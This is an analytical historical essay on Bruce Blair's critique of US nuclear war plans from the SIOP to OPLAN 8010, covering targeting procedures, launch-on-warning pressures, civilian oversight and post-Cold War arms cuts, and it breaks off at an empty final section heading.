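# Bruce Blair's critique of US nuclear war plans, from the SIOP to OPLAN 8010

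## What the US nuclear war plan was and how Blair came to study it

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the United States' plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. It assigned the country's long-range nuclear weapons, carried by bombers, submarines and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), to targets in the Soviet Union, its allies and, for much of the period, China, and set the timing of the strikes. A staff at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), near Omaha, Nebraska, prepared the plan until 1992, when a new Strategic Command (STRATCOM) took over. Bruce Blair (1947–2020), a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued for decades that the secret plan did much to determine the forces it was supposed to direct.

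The SIOP began as an attempt to merge the competing target plans of the Air Force and the Navy. President Eisenhower put the head of SAC in charge of a single target list and a single plan, and a new body, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, drew them up. The staff finished the first edition in December 1960. It was named SIOP-62 because it took effect in July 1961, at the start of fiscal year 1962.

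*Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) traces the plans that followed the SIOP. Operations Plan (OPLAN) 8044 replaced the last SIOP in 2003, because officials wanted a family of smaller plans for more adversaries and scenarios instead of one large plan. OPLAN 8010 followed in February 2008. The current version, OPLAN 8010-12, dates from July 2012, and STRATCOM has revised it several times, including in April 2019. Analysts believe it covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The plans changed in substance as well as name, but the current one still includes large strike options, and its broad categories of targets are probably still those of the Cold War.

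### From the president's directive to an attack option

The fullest official account of the planning is GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by the audit office of Congress. The auditors read manuals, heard a briefing and interviewed officials, but they had no access to the policy documents or to the details of the plan. What they produced is a description of how officials said the system worked. (The Pentagon checked the draft and found it accurate apart from a few minor points.)

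Planning started with a presidential directive, which was usually broad. The directive in force in 1991 was one Ronald Reagan had issued in November 1981. It required a range of attack options, set general objectives and categories of targets, and called for a reserve force. It also required command and control that could survive an attack, meaning the leaders, warning sensors, command posts and communications needed to order or withhold a launch.

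The secretary of defense turned the president's directive into a targeting policy of fewer than twenty pages, the Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons, or NUWEP. It covered planning assumptions, objectives, types of target and constraints, such as limits on damage to the surroundings. One objective in the 1974 edition was moderate damage to facilities that made up about 70 percent of each enemy's war-supporting economy. Specialists call the directive and the policy together "employment guidance."

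The Joint Chiefs of Staff then expanded on this guidance in a nuclear annex of about 250 pages to their Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan. The annex specified how many attack options the planners in Omaha should prepare, what each should accomplish and how much damage each kind of target should suffer. Before changing the NUWEP, Pentagon staff asked the Omaha planners how they would interpret the new wording. GAO reports this as a precaution against misunderstanding, but it presumably also gave the planners some say in their own instructions.

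The staff in Omaha then needed about 18 months to build a plan. They began with a Defense Intelligence Agency inventory of possible targets and selected the installations that fitted the guidance to form the National Target Base. Its four categories were nuclear forces, political and military leadership, other military forces, and the industry that supports a war. A computer model then grouped the installations under aimpoints, the points on the ground to which planners assign weapons. One aimpoint may cover several targets, so the number of targets in a plan can differ a good deal from the number of aimpoints.

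Planners then chose a weapon for each target. They compared the range, explosive yield, accuracy and delivery speed of the available weapons with the target's location and hardness, and considered how quickly it had to be destroyed. They worked out routes and arrival times so that one American warhead would not destroy another on its way in. In the early plans, the basic element was a "strike timing sheet" for each bomber or missile, according to internal SAC histories published in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007).

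To judge the result, the staff calculated a damage expectancy, which is the probability that a weapon arrives multiplied by the probability that it then does the required damage:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The probability of arrival depends on whether the weapon survives until launch, whether it works, and whether it gets through the enemy's defenses. Survival before launch matters a great deal for Blair's argument. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a missile is 90 percent reliable, faces no defenses, and has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target if it arrives. Fired before an enemy strike, it has a damage expectancy of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If only one such missile in five would survive the strike, the damage expectancy of a missile held until afterward falls to 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16. Planners could get back to 0.81 by aiming ten of these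 missiles at the same target. They could also assign the target to a weapon that is harder to destroy, accept less damage, or rely on firing before the enemy strike.

Real planners did assign several weapons to an aimpoint when one was not enough. But they had no fixed score to reach for an attack option as a whole, so they could use their judgment. For SIOP-62, the military command had set a minimum of 75 percent assurance that a weapon would reach its target, but the plan averaged 85 percent, which, as Burr notes, raised the number of weapons required.

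The finished plan was a set of attack options, each a prearranged package of strikes. SIOP-62 had 16, which differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare, from an immediate launch of the weapons on alert to a launch of everything after 28 hours. SIOP-63, the next edition, had five, two of them for striking first on firm evidence that an attack was coming. Later plans contained both major and small options. A president would choose among them using the "football", a briefcase carried by a military aide. Blair said in *Bruce Blair*, a National Park Service interview, that Jimmy Carter found the briefcase's contents indecipherable and ordered simple cartoons instead. One might show missiles heading for military targets, and another might show them heading for Moscow and Leningrad.

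In 1991, GAO described regular oversight of whether the plan followed the guidance, carried out by a select group of civilians in the defense secretary's office. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) describes much weaker oversight in earlier decades. Presidents from the 1960s on tried to get more choice about the level of destruction, but according to Burr, civilians did not check how the staff in Nebraska carried out the presidents' instructions. Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s, and there was no thorough civilian review until the end of the Cold War. If Burr is right, an orderly process leading from presidential guidance to specific aimpoints describes the SIOP's later years better than its first two decades.

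The sequence has lasted, although the defense secretary's paper is now called the Guidance for the Employment of the Force and STRATCOM now does the work of the old planning staff. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012), an update that Congress ordered, reports that officials said the process had stayed "virtually unchanged" since 1991.

### A silo missile with thirty minutes left

Most of the terms in the dispute over Blair's work can be explained with one example. An American missile is in an underground silo, and satellites and radars indicate that an enemy warhead will destroy the silo in 30 minutes.

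Launch on warning means that the president orders the missile fired before the incoming warhead lands. (Officials often say "launch under attack", and many writers use the two terms interchangeably.) Nothing has exploded yet, so the order relies on sensor reports, and if those are false, the United States has started a nuclear war. The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means absorbing the strike and then deciding how to retaliate. The president then knows for certain what has happened, but this missile has been destroyed and can't carry out its part of the plan.

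The president would have less than thirty minutes to decide, because detecting and assessing the attack, finding the president and sending out the order all take up part of that time. Blair put the time left for the decision about the silo missiles at 10 minutes at most, The Japan Times (2017) reported. He told the National Park Service that crews in his day could decode an order, take out the keys and fire in 60 seconds.

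Aiming an American missile at a Russian silo is an example of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces and the systems that support and command them. (Some authors use the word more widely and include war industry.) A loaded silo is a time-urgent target, unlike an oil refinery, because its missile may be launched before the American warhead arrives. American submarine missiles don't have to be fired quickly to survive, since an enemy cannot target a submarine it cannot find. An American silo missile aimed at a Russian silo is under pressure to be fired quickly for two reasons, because it may be destroyed before launch and because the Russian silo may be empty by the time its warhead arrives.

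### What the government has released

No complete SIOP is public. The government had not declassified one by 2007, when Burr published the SAC histories, and Kristensen and colleagues still found very little public information about the strike plans in 2025. Congress also had trouble when it tried to see the plan.

Outsiders have many documents about the plan. The SAC histories of SIOP-62 and SIOP-63 describe options, damage goals and disputes between the services. In 2009, after an appeal, a review panel released more of these histories, showing that the first SIOP had 1,043 aimpoints, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The panel still withheld the total for SIOP-63, which was then more than 45 years old. Researchers can also read the 1974 NUWEP and the nuclear directives of Carter and Reagan.

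The record is thinner for the plans after 2003. STRATCOM has released parts of OPLAN 8010-12 and 26 pages of a 123-page briefing on OPLAN 8044, but censors removed nearly everything about Russia and China from the briefing pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators*. The public can therefore check the planning rules fairly well and the early plans in part. Recent target numbers come mostly from outside estimates and from people who had access or knew those who did.

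### Launch officer, then critic

Blair was one of those people. He served in the Air Force in the early 1970s, first in an underground launch center in Montana, where he and a crewmate controlled ten Minuteman missiles and had backup responsibility for forty more. He was on duty in October 1973 when the Nixon administration raised the alert level during the Arab-Israeli war. The two men took out the launch codes and keys and strapped themselves into their chairs in case a nuclear explosion shook the capsule. He then moved to Omaha as a support officer for Looking Glass, SAC's airborne command post, which was meant to send the launch order if ground centers could not. He recalled in *MAD Fiction* (Blair 2014), a review of a book on nuclear accidents, that nobody in the unit had much confidence that the aircraft would survive or get the order through.

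That doubt became the subject of his research. He began a doctorate in operations research at Yale, spent five years of it on leave at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and finished in 1984 with a thesis on command and control, *Headless Horseman of the Apocalypse*. From 1982 to 1985 he also directed a study of the same weaknesses for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, but the Pentagon suppressed the report. He was a senior fellow at Brookings from 1987 to 2000, then wrote a regular column on nuclear policy for the Center for Defense Information, a research group. He co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and joined Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security in 2013.

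The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, called Blair the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. General George Lee Butler, the first commander of STRATCOM, wrote to the physicist Frank von Hippel that he had helped Blair as far as secrecy allowed (von Hippel 2023, *Bruce Blair*). Such help does not appear in footnotes, so readers have difficulty checking claims that may rest on it. *MAD Fiction*, for example, estimates that 125 American weapons were then assigned to Moscow but cites no source. Blair's work as a launch officer in the 1970s taught him how fast the missiles could be launched, but it did not by itself show him how planners in Omaha chose their targets.

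### Three claims

Blair usually presented his thesis as a single story. It contains three claims, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

1. The plan inflated the arsenal. A long list of targets, with high damage goals for each, made a large number of warheads look necessary. Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018), in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, still held that planning to fight a nuclear war served to justify far more weapons than deterrence needed. GAO, in both 1991 and 2012, called the link between targeting and the size of the force "indirect", because planners mostly allocate weapons that already exist. Blair himself described the SIOP as a "capabilities" plan, in which SAC set out to use everything it had, and on that description the arsenal shaped the target list at least as much as the reverse. But GAO also found that SAC projected its future needs from the current target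 base, and that a fall in damage expectancy would quite likely lead to requests for more forces. Estimates of how hard some Soviet targets were had changed several times, and only one of those changes followed from anything the Soviets had built.

2. The plan fixed American targeting on enemy nuclear forces. Blair and his co-authors describe these forces, with the systems that launch and command them, as the main object of the strike plans even in 2018. The difficulty here is to say who was responsible. The Joint Chiefs' guidance for SIOP-63 already demanded a 90 percent expectancy of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear-related targets, so at least some of the emphasis came from above Omaha.

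3. The plan made rapid launch necessary. In Blair's account, SAC gave critical targets to silo missiles that had to be fired on warning to survive, and so "effectively stripped presidents of any ability to ride out an attack". This is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to document. When he lists the details of the plan that SAC may have hidden from Henry Kissinger, this assignment of targets among them, he introduces the list with "One can speculate". Butler's own phrase was that the system "powerfully biased" a president toward launching before the first warhead arrived, and a strong bias is less than a necessity.

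## The Cold War plan and the pressure to launch before impact

In the notes to *MAD Fiction*, Blair explains how the target list could put pressure on a president to launch early. Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to use all its weapons against a list that peaked in 1986 at about 16,000 targets in the Soviet bloc, including hundreds of cities and more than 10,000 military targets. To destroy that many, SAC had to ready the weapons that were not normally on alert and launch them before Soviet warheads arrived, either by striking first or by launching on warning. Critical targets were also assigned to vulnerable silo missiles, so a president who rode out an attack before retaliating would be abandoning the plan.

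### From a long target list to a vulnerable missile

Blair cites no source for the 16,000 targets, but Butler gives a total of the same order. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalled finding 12,500 targets in the plan after he took command of the nuclear forces in 1991. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written two books on nuclear strategy, said in the NPR interview *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America* that the United States had 12,000 strategic weapons in the last years of the Cold War. If each aimpoint covered several targets, 12,000 weapons could cover 16,000 targets, but planners who also wanted several weapons on many of those targets would have had few left over.

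Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, gives more exact figures for 1971, taken from a declassified study by a National Security Council committee under Henry Kissinger. The largest pre-emptive option in that year's plan assigned 4,200 weapons to 6,500 installations. A smaller option, against the main command centers and the Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, assigned 3,200 weapons to 1,700 installations, or about three-quarters of the largest option's weapons for about a quarter of its targets. Yet the committee's analysts concluded that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability".

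The retaliatory version of the largest option assigned 4,000 weapons, only 5 percent fewer than the pre-emptive one. That fits Blair's account, since a force that had ridden out a Soviet attack would presumably have lost much more than 5 percent of its weapons. But planners may have assigned some weapons that they expected to lose in such an attack.

Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show how the Air Force turned a list of targets into a request for missiles in the 1960s. It counted 600 time-urgent targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Because some missiles would fail, it assigned an average of 1.67 Minutemen to each target, for a total of about 1,000. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert asked for 1,200 because he expected satellites to find more targets. The target list thus produced a demand for forces, consistent with Blair's first claim, but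 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a civilian, limited the number to 1,000.

Von Hippel recounts that in the late 1970s the Pentagon concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy a significant fraction of the Minuteman force in its silos in a surprise attack. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, agreed that the Soviet Union had enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American silo. But he thought most estimates of the likely losses were greatly exaggerated, partly because nobody knew how reliable or accurate the missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch. If he was right, the United States would have lost fewer missiles by riding out an attack than planners feared, though their fear could still have shaped the plan.

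Blair also suggests that SAC assigned critical targets to these missiles to make launch on warning unavoidable. But silo missiles were fast and accurate, so any planner would have picked them for hard, urgent targets anyway. A targeting review for the Carter administration also found that the set of targets for the silo missiles was "not in itself planned to meet any specific objective". That finding is hard to reconcile with a deliberate scheme, although a bias toward early launch could have developed without one.

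### The Moscow numbers and the hidden plan

Blair wrote that US planners assigned 400 weapons to the Moscow metropolitan area and aimed 69 at a single anti-missile radar in the suburb of Pushkino. The best check on these numbers comes from Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official who led the first civilian investigation of the targeting in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Kaplan told NPR that Miller found 69 warheads aimed at one Moscow anti-missile site and 500 weapons aimed at Moscow as a whole. *#Reviewing The Bomb*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Kaplan's book, gives Miller's count as 689 weapons within fifty miles of the city.

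So the figure of 69 has support, and the totals may differ because people drew the boundary of Moscow in different places. But Blair doesn't say where he got his numbers. He may have heard the figure from somebody who knew Miller's findings, in which case the two accounts aren't independent. He also listed it among the things SAC may have hidden from Kissinger, who had left office about a decade before Miller's team counted.

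Miller's team found the same excess elsewhere. The plan sent 17 weapons to an Arctic bomber base that the Soviets could use for only a few months of the year. In Moscow, a factory, a railroad yard and the Ministry of Defense all lay within range of one weapon, but the planners had given separate instructions for destroying each. They also counted only the damage from blast, leaving out fire and radiation, and so underrated what each weapon would do. (Miller looked into the other effects but never had enough reliable data to change the rule.)

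According to Kaplan, Miller and his staff cut the 12,000 weapons to 5,888 without questioning what the plan was supposed to hit. If that is right, about half the weapons were in the plan because of how planners calculated the number they needed, and no president's policy called for them. Kaplan's account is better evidence for Blair's first claim than anything Blair cites. Kaplan also quotes General Jack Chain, who commanded SAC in the 1980s, telling a hearing, "I need 10,000 weapons because I have 10,000 targets."

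Blair's charge that the planners hid the plan from civilians is better supported than his numbers. According to a 2016 article from the Center for Public Integrity, Miller wrote in a chapter of Butler's memoir that the military authorities who controlled the target list had for decades "thwarted every effort" by civilian officials to understand it. He found so many explosions planned in and around cities that a president could not in practice have spared them, which Blair had also alleged. Even Butler, who had policy responsibility for the plan while he served in Washington, did not see all of it until he took command. Blair adds that the civilians who were supposed to align the plan with policy could not look at the "black book" of options in the president's briefcase until Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, insisted.

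Miller is a useful witness because he does not share Blair's politics. He still favors a substantial nuclear arsenal and says he and his colleagues fixed the problems he found.

### A command system that might not survive

Blair's early work concerned another cause of early launch, the weakness of command and control. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), he argued that strategists had spent twenty-five years calculating how many weapons would survive a Soviet attack and had neglected the system needed to direct those weapons. He concluded that this system was too vulnerable to support effective retaliation, and that its vulnerability gave the Soviet Union an incentive to strike first.

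The vulnerability of the command system would create pressure to launch early even if the targets changed. Suppose the United States had dropped every Soviet silo from its target list, scrapped its own silo missiles and relied on submarines aimed at oil refineries. Neither the targets nor the missiles would then require a quick launch. But the submarine crews would still need an order, and a few warheads on Washington and the main command posts might leave nobody able to send one. The president's last dependable chance to retaliate would therefore come before those warheads landed. Sturdier command posts would help, and so would letting somebody else give the order, which several presidents did by granting generals conditional authority to launch. But delegation also allows more people to start a nuclear war. Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, counted it among the dangers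 of the Cold War command systems, along with launch on warning and unreliable sensors.

His study for the Office of Technology Assessment dealt with the same weakness, and it alarmed the Pentagon. Officials raised its classification so high that only the president and a few top defense officials could read it, according to Time's *Dangerous Document*. Blair could no longer read his own report, despite his top-secret clearance. The Pentagon sent a man to collect the copies and burn them in an incinerator at the offices of the Joint Chiefs, and a senior officer called the report "the single most dangerous document I have ever seen." The Los Angeles Times' March 1986 editorial *Panic at the Pentagon* pointed out that Blair and others had already published similar conclusions, in less detail, in books that anyone could buy.

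The burning shows that officials found the report sensitive, but not that they found it correct. The Pentagon's own studies offer better evidence on that point. A study from mid-1981 examined whether the command system could carry out a launch under attack. In one scenario, the attack on the American command system came only three and a half minutes after the first Soviet submarine missile left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. The study put the chance of an assured launch at "extremely low", even with American forces on high alert. The Reagan administration then spent heavily to improve the system, so the finding describes the start of the 1980s better than the end.

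It also complicates the simple version of Blair's argument, because if the order could not get out in time, launch on warning would not have made the plan work either. Blair accepted this. In *MAD Fiction* he calls launch on warning impractical, because missiles from submarines off the American coast could have destroyed Washington before anyone told the president about them. He concludes that planners on both sides came to prefer striking first, while leaders, communications and weapons were intact.

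Leitenberg judged that declassified papers gave strong evidence that American commanders intended to use their forces pre-emptively against Soviet nuclear targets, but he left open whether civilians would have ordered it. After hearing an estimate that Soviet retaliation would kill 30 million Americans, John F. Kennedy concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us", but the option stayed in the plan.

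Blair argued that the SIOP could have been stopped after it began, correcting Eric Schlosser's claim that nobody could alter, slow or stop it once it was in motion. In *MAD Fiction*, his review of Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, Blair pointed out that a coded order could have set a definite time for all forces to cease their strikes. Crews kept the codes for this order in the same safe as the launch codes. The order could not have recalled missiles already in flight, and it would have had to travel over communications that the first explosions might have destroyed.

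### The launch-under-attack option

SAC was interested in firing on warning before any formal option to do so existed. In 1968 its planners studied a possible Soviet tactic of exploding warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. They thought firing on warning was the "best military answer" but called it "politically unacceptable", though they expected the objections might fade. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974.

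Civilian officials had objected to launching on warning. According to a witness, McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never do so while he was defense secretary, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. Blair's complaints about the size of the arsenal and the speed of launch are in tension, since waiting can require more missiles. In 1969, Nixon's White House wanted to publicly dismiss launch on warning as "dangerous and irresponsible". Half of the initial reports from one US radar system were false.

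Harold Brown was the most important civilian on the other side. As an arms control negotiator in 1970, he argued that an ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition for the Soviets, because they could not count on destroying the missiles before launch. He admitted that the tactic was not certain to work, and at that stage he did not necessarily want to adopt it as doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, a member of Kissinger's staff, doubted that the capability would even deter an attack, because in a crisis it might lead one side or the other to act too soon.

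Brown became Carter's defense secretary in 1977, and a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the plan on October 1, 1979. In a 1978 study, his own analysts had accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence by keeping Soviet leaders uncertain, but rejected it as a way of keeping the missile force effective. A president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The targeting review that Brown then began to put into effect treated launch under attack as an interim measure, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

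Within weeks of the option's arrival, Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House national security staff asked in a memo for its removal. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. He also saw little sense in the option's targets, which were "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military sites. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the incoming American warheads. The memo probably never got past Odom's boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

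Odom's point about the silos also matters for Blair's argument. After a full Soviet launch, the counterforce case for launching quickly would mostly disappear, and the main remaining reason would be to use American missiles before they were destroyed. But the Soviets might well have held some missiles back. Paul Nitze, the best-known American to warn of a Soviet attack on the American silos, expected it to require only a small part of the Soviet force.

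The option grew in the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles. The National Security Archive reports that SAC had persuaded Brown that a Minuteman-only attack could not achieve the plan's objectives. This comes close to demonstrating Blair's mechanism, since the plan's requirements enlarged an option that civilians had meant to keep small. But the Archive's source is Blair's own 1993 book, so its account isn't independent confirmation.

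Presidential policy only partly followed SAC. Carter's 1980 directive, PD-59, called for prepared options to launch vulnerable missiles on warning but did not make launching on warning the policy. Reagan's directive NSDD 13 moved further from SAC's position, stating that the United States did not intend to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It ordered the military to be ready to launch bombers on warning, since a president could recall them. It also required that Soviet planners remain uncertain whether the United States would fire its missiles before impact, which meant keeping the ability to do so.

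### Planners and civilians

Presidents formally kept the choice of whether to launch before impact, but by Butler's account the plan took most of it away. He told the writer Jonathan Schell that national policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that the people who ran the forces never accepted this. In practice they moved to "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Butler also took part in monthly attack drills in which the person standing in for the president always asked him what to do. A president with perhaps ten minutes to decide would have relied heavily on the general whose staff had written the plan.

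Miller's account agrees with Butler's on the main point. He wrote that the plan left no room for waiting until enemy warheads exploded, and that no senior targeting officer "could believe a president would not choose" to launch before they did. The two men were close friends and told their stories in the same book, so their accounts are not fully independent. But Miller's wording suggests a less sinister motive than the one Blair proposes. Officers who assumed the president would launch early would have built a plan that depended on it, without intending to trap him.

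Civilians played a larger part in this than Blair's phrase about stripping presidents of their options suggests. Brown argued for a launch-on-warning option and put it into the plan. Kissinger and other senior officials in the Ford administration wanted to keep the Soviets unsure whether the missiles would be launched on warning, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no harm in looking irrational. Blair himself wrote in *MAD Fiction* that Brown "cooked up new options for launch-on-warning", which is hard to reconcile with his picture of a rogue staff in Omaha.

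Civilians appear to have wanted the ability to launch early mainly for its effect on Soviet calculations, and SAC seems to have then built a plan that could hardly work without it. Declassified documents support the first claim, while the evidence for the second comes mostly from Butler, Miller and Blair. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that launch under attack was central to the plan until the 1980s, and that it remains an option but is no longer the required response.

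## After the Cold War: target lists, arms cuts and the dispute over alert

In 2000, more than eight years after the Soviet Union broke up, senators asked why the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not go below 2,500 strategic warheads. Blair answered that the SIOP still contained 2,260 vital targets in Russia. If the president's guidance required planners to cover those targets, the chiefs could hardly endorse a force too small to do so. The question had practical importance because Washington and Moscow had agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads each in START III, a proposed successor to the first two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, and in November 2000 Russia said it would consider 1,500.

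### From 2,260 targets to 2,500 warheads

The two numbers give about 1.1 warheads per target, a lower ratio than planners normally used. In *The Matrix of Deterrence*, Kristensen (2001) analyzed force studies that STRATCOM had partly declassified. One of them, the Phoenix Study that SAC completed in 1991, used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, to allow for warheads that would fail or not get through. At that rate, 2,500 warheads cover 1,000 aimpoints, which Kristensen estimated would include 1,050 to 1,430 targets. His figures imply that 2,260 targets would need roughly 4,000 to 5,400 warheads.

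If the rule still held, Blair's target count implies that the chiefs should have refused anything below 4,000, not just anything below 2,500. They may have expected each warhead to destroy more targets, or accepted that some targets would go uncovered. The rule is also rough, and censors removed the more detailed versions. Either way, the target count alone does not yield a floor of 2,500, because somebody also had to decide how much damage was enough.

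The military did reason from targets, though. Defending START II's limit of 3,500 warheads before the Senate, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it would still let the United States threaten "a broad enough range of high value political and military targets." *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* (1999), a chapter in a Brookings book on deep cuts, quotes him and attributes officials' reluctance to cut further largely to their attachment to counterforce. Kristensen found that the force STRATCOM preferred in 1992 essentially became the national posture. In a study the next year, STRATCOM called deeper cuts "unjustifiable" unless the remaining weapons became much more flexible. Kristensen does not think STRATCOM dictated policy, but he shows that its analysis of the war plan strongly influenced it.

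Officials also had reasons for wanting a large force that did not depend on there being 2,260 targets in Russia. A policy review known as the Reed-Wheeler report argued that allies would not trust the protection of a country with only a few hundred weapons, and might build their own. The Joint Chiefs also worried that cuts would reduce their flexibility and endanger one of the three kinds of forces (bombers, submarines and land-based missiles).

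### How the target list shrank

The target list began to shrink before the Soviet Union dissolved, which suggests the plan was less immovable than Blair sometimes implied. In April 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that a two-year Pentagon review, apparently the one Miller led, was deleting well over 1,000 targets and perhaps more than 2,000. About 1,000 were in Eastern Europe, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. Others were Soviet sites that had never made much sense as targets, such as reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts.

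The newspaper's sources credited the revolutions in Eastern Europe, falling budgets, the expected arms treaty, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's willingness to spend time on the subject. They also said that military leaders had asked for the review, because one former senior officer thought the forces had "grown almost mindlessly." That fits poorly with a story in which the military always defends the target list against civilians. But the article also reports that planners had for decades added targets to keep pace with warhead production, which supports Blair's description of the SIOP as a plan to use whatever SAC had.

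Estimates of the list's length vary. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, gave 12,500 targets at the end of the Cold War and about 2,500 in 2001. About 2,000 of those 2,500 were in Russia, 300 to 400 in China and 100 to 200 elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times put the Soviet bloc total before the 1991 cuts at 8,500, and Kristensen put the SIOP's total in 1991 at about 7,000. Some of these figures may include all potential targets, and others only those to which planners had assigned weapons. Even from 7,000, a fall to 2,500 is a cut of nearly two-thirds in ten years.

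The arsenal shrank much less than the target list. The number of US strategic warheads fell 40 percent, from about 12,000 at the start of the decade to about 7,200 in 2001, so the ratio of warheads to targets rose from roughly one to almost three. A long target list may have been a reason to keep a large arsenal, but shortening the list did not shrink the arsenal in proportion. NRDC blamed the SIOP for exercising a "veto" over arms reduction, but acknowledged that the talks had also stalled over the ratification of START II and American missile defense.

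Arms cuts also shortened the list. By mid-2001, Russia had 360 working missile silos, and 711 others in Russia and the former Soviet republics had been dismantled. Each silo Russia closed gave American planners one fewer urgent target, so they could manage with fewer warheads. Blair argues that target lists drive the number of weapons, but treaties could reverse the process by cutting weapons first.

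### Clinton's guidance and the return of China

The best evidence that the war plan could delay an arms cut comes from 1997, when the Clinton administration was deciding how few warheads it could accept in START III. According to McKinzie and colleagues, nuclear planners and commanders objected that STRATCOM could not comply with the existing guidance with 2,500 warheads. The administration responded by changing the guidance.

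Clinton signed the new directive, PDD-60, in November 1997. It replaced Reagan's 1981 directive and dropped the aim of prevailing in a long nuclear war. According to The Spokesman-Review, Robert Bell, a defense official on the National Security Council staff, told reporters that the old guidance had been "unrealizable." The text is still secret, but press accounts and officials' remarks give its outline. The directive kept options for attacking Russia's nuclear forces and its military and civilian leaders. It reportedly also kept the option of striking Russian targets first, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, and allowed the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation to deter chemical and biological attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons* concluded that the United States did little in these years to change the basic tenets of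 its nuclear strategy.

This episode supports Blair's claim that the plan's requirements were a real obstacle to a lower number. But those requirements rested on instructions that a president could rewrite, and the military accepted 2,500 warheads once Clinton had rewritten them. NRDC's sources credited the new directive with cutting the target list to about 2,500. A president who wanted 1,500 warheads could presumably have rewritten the instructions again, though this would have meant another argument with STRATCOM over how much damage was enough.

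The directive also let planners add targets in China. STRATCOM put China back in the SIOP in 1998, after an absence of 16 years, and Kristensen expected its importance to grow as the number of Russian targets fell. A planning document obtained by the Federation of American Scientists showed that, after September 2001, White House guidance led to new strike options against regional states seeking weapons of mass destruction.

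### What senators could find out

Congress had little basis for judging any of this. In May 2000, the Senate Armed Services Committee held its first hearing on nuclear war planning since the end of the Cold War. Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, testified that American forces had to be able to threaten whatever a potential adversary "most values." Admiral Richard Mies, the head of STRATCOM, said they had to meet "the worst threats we can reasonably postulate." Almost any number of warheads might meet or fail to meet these standards. The two men also briefed senators in June. That year, NRDC reported, the officials in charge of the SIOP would not say, even in closed session, how many civilians an attack on Russia would kill.

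Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat and the ranking member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted to see the targets and suspected that anyone who saw them would conclude that the country needed fewer weapons. *Kerrey Rebuffed, Frustrated In Attempt To See Nuclear Targets Plan* (Smalley, 2000) describes a meeting at which officials gave him three reasons for refusing. They said they had not brought the detailed data, so he offered to reschedule. They said some people in the room lacked clearance, so he proposed that those people leave. Finally, they said that only a "gang of twelve" members of Congress could receive the information, and he replied that he had belonged to that group and had never received it.

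Kerrey's staff eventually made a chart of the different answers from seven sources. When Kerrey raised the restrictions with Defense Secretary William Cohen in October 2000, Cohen reportedly said he did not know the reason for them either. Kerrey followed up with a letter, which the Pentagon had still not answered in late December, shortly before he left the Senate.

Because of the secrecy, Blair's figure of 2,260 could not be checked against an official one. He later gave a slightly different number, 2,360 Russian targets, which The Nation's *Bush’s Nuclear Brinksmanship* reported in late 2001. NRDC's figure of about 2,000 is in the same range, but it came from unnamed sources, and NRDC was not entirely independent of Blair. Three of the four people who wrote its report also wrote *Toward True Security* (2001) with him and others, and both publications appeared in June 2001.

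### A war plan on a personal computer

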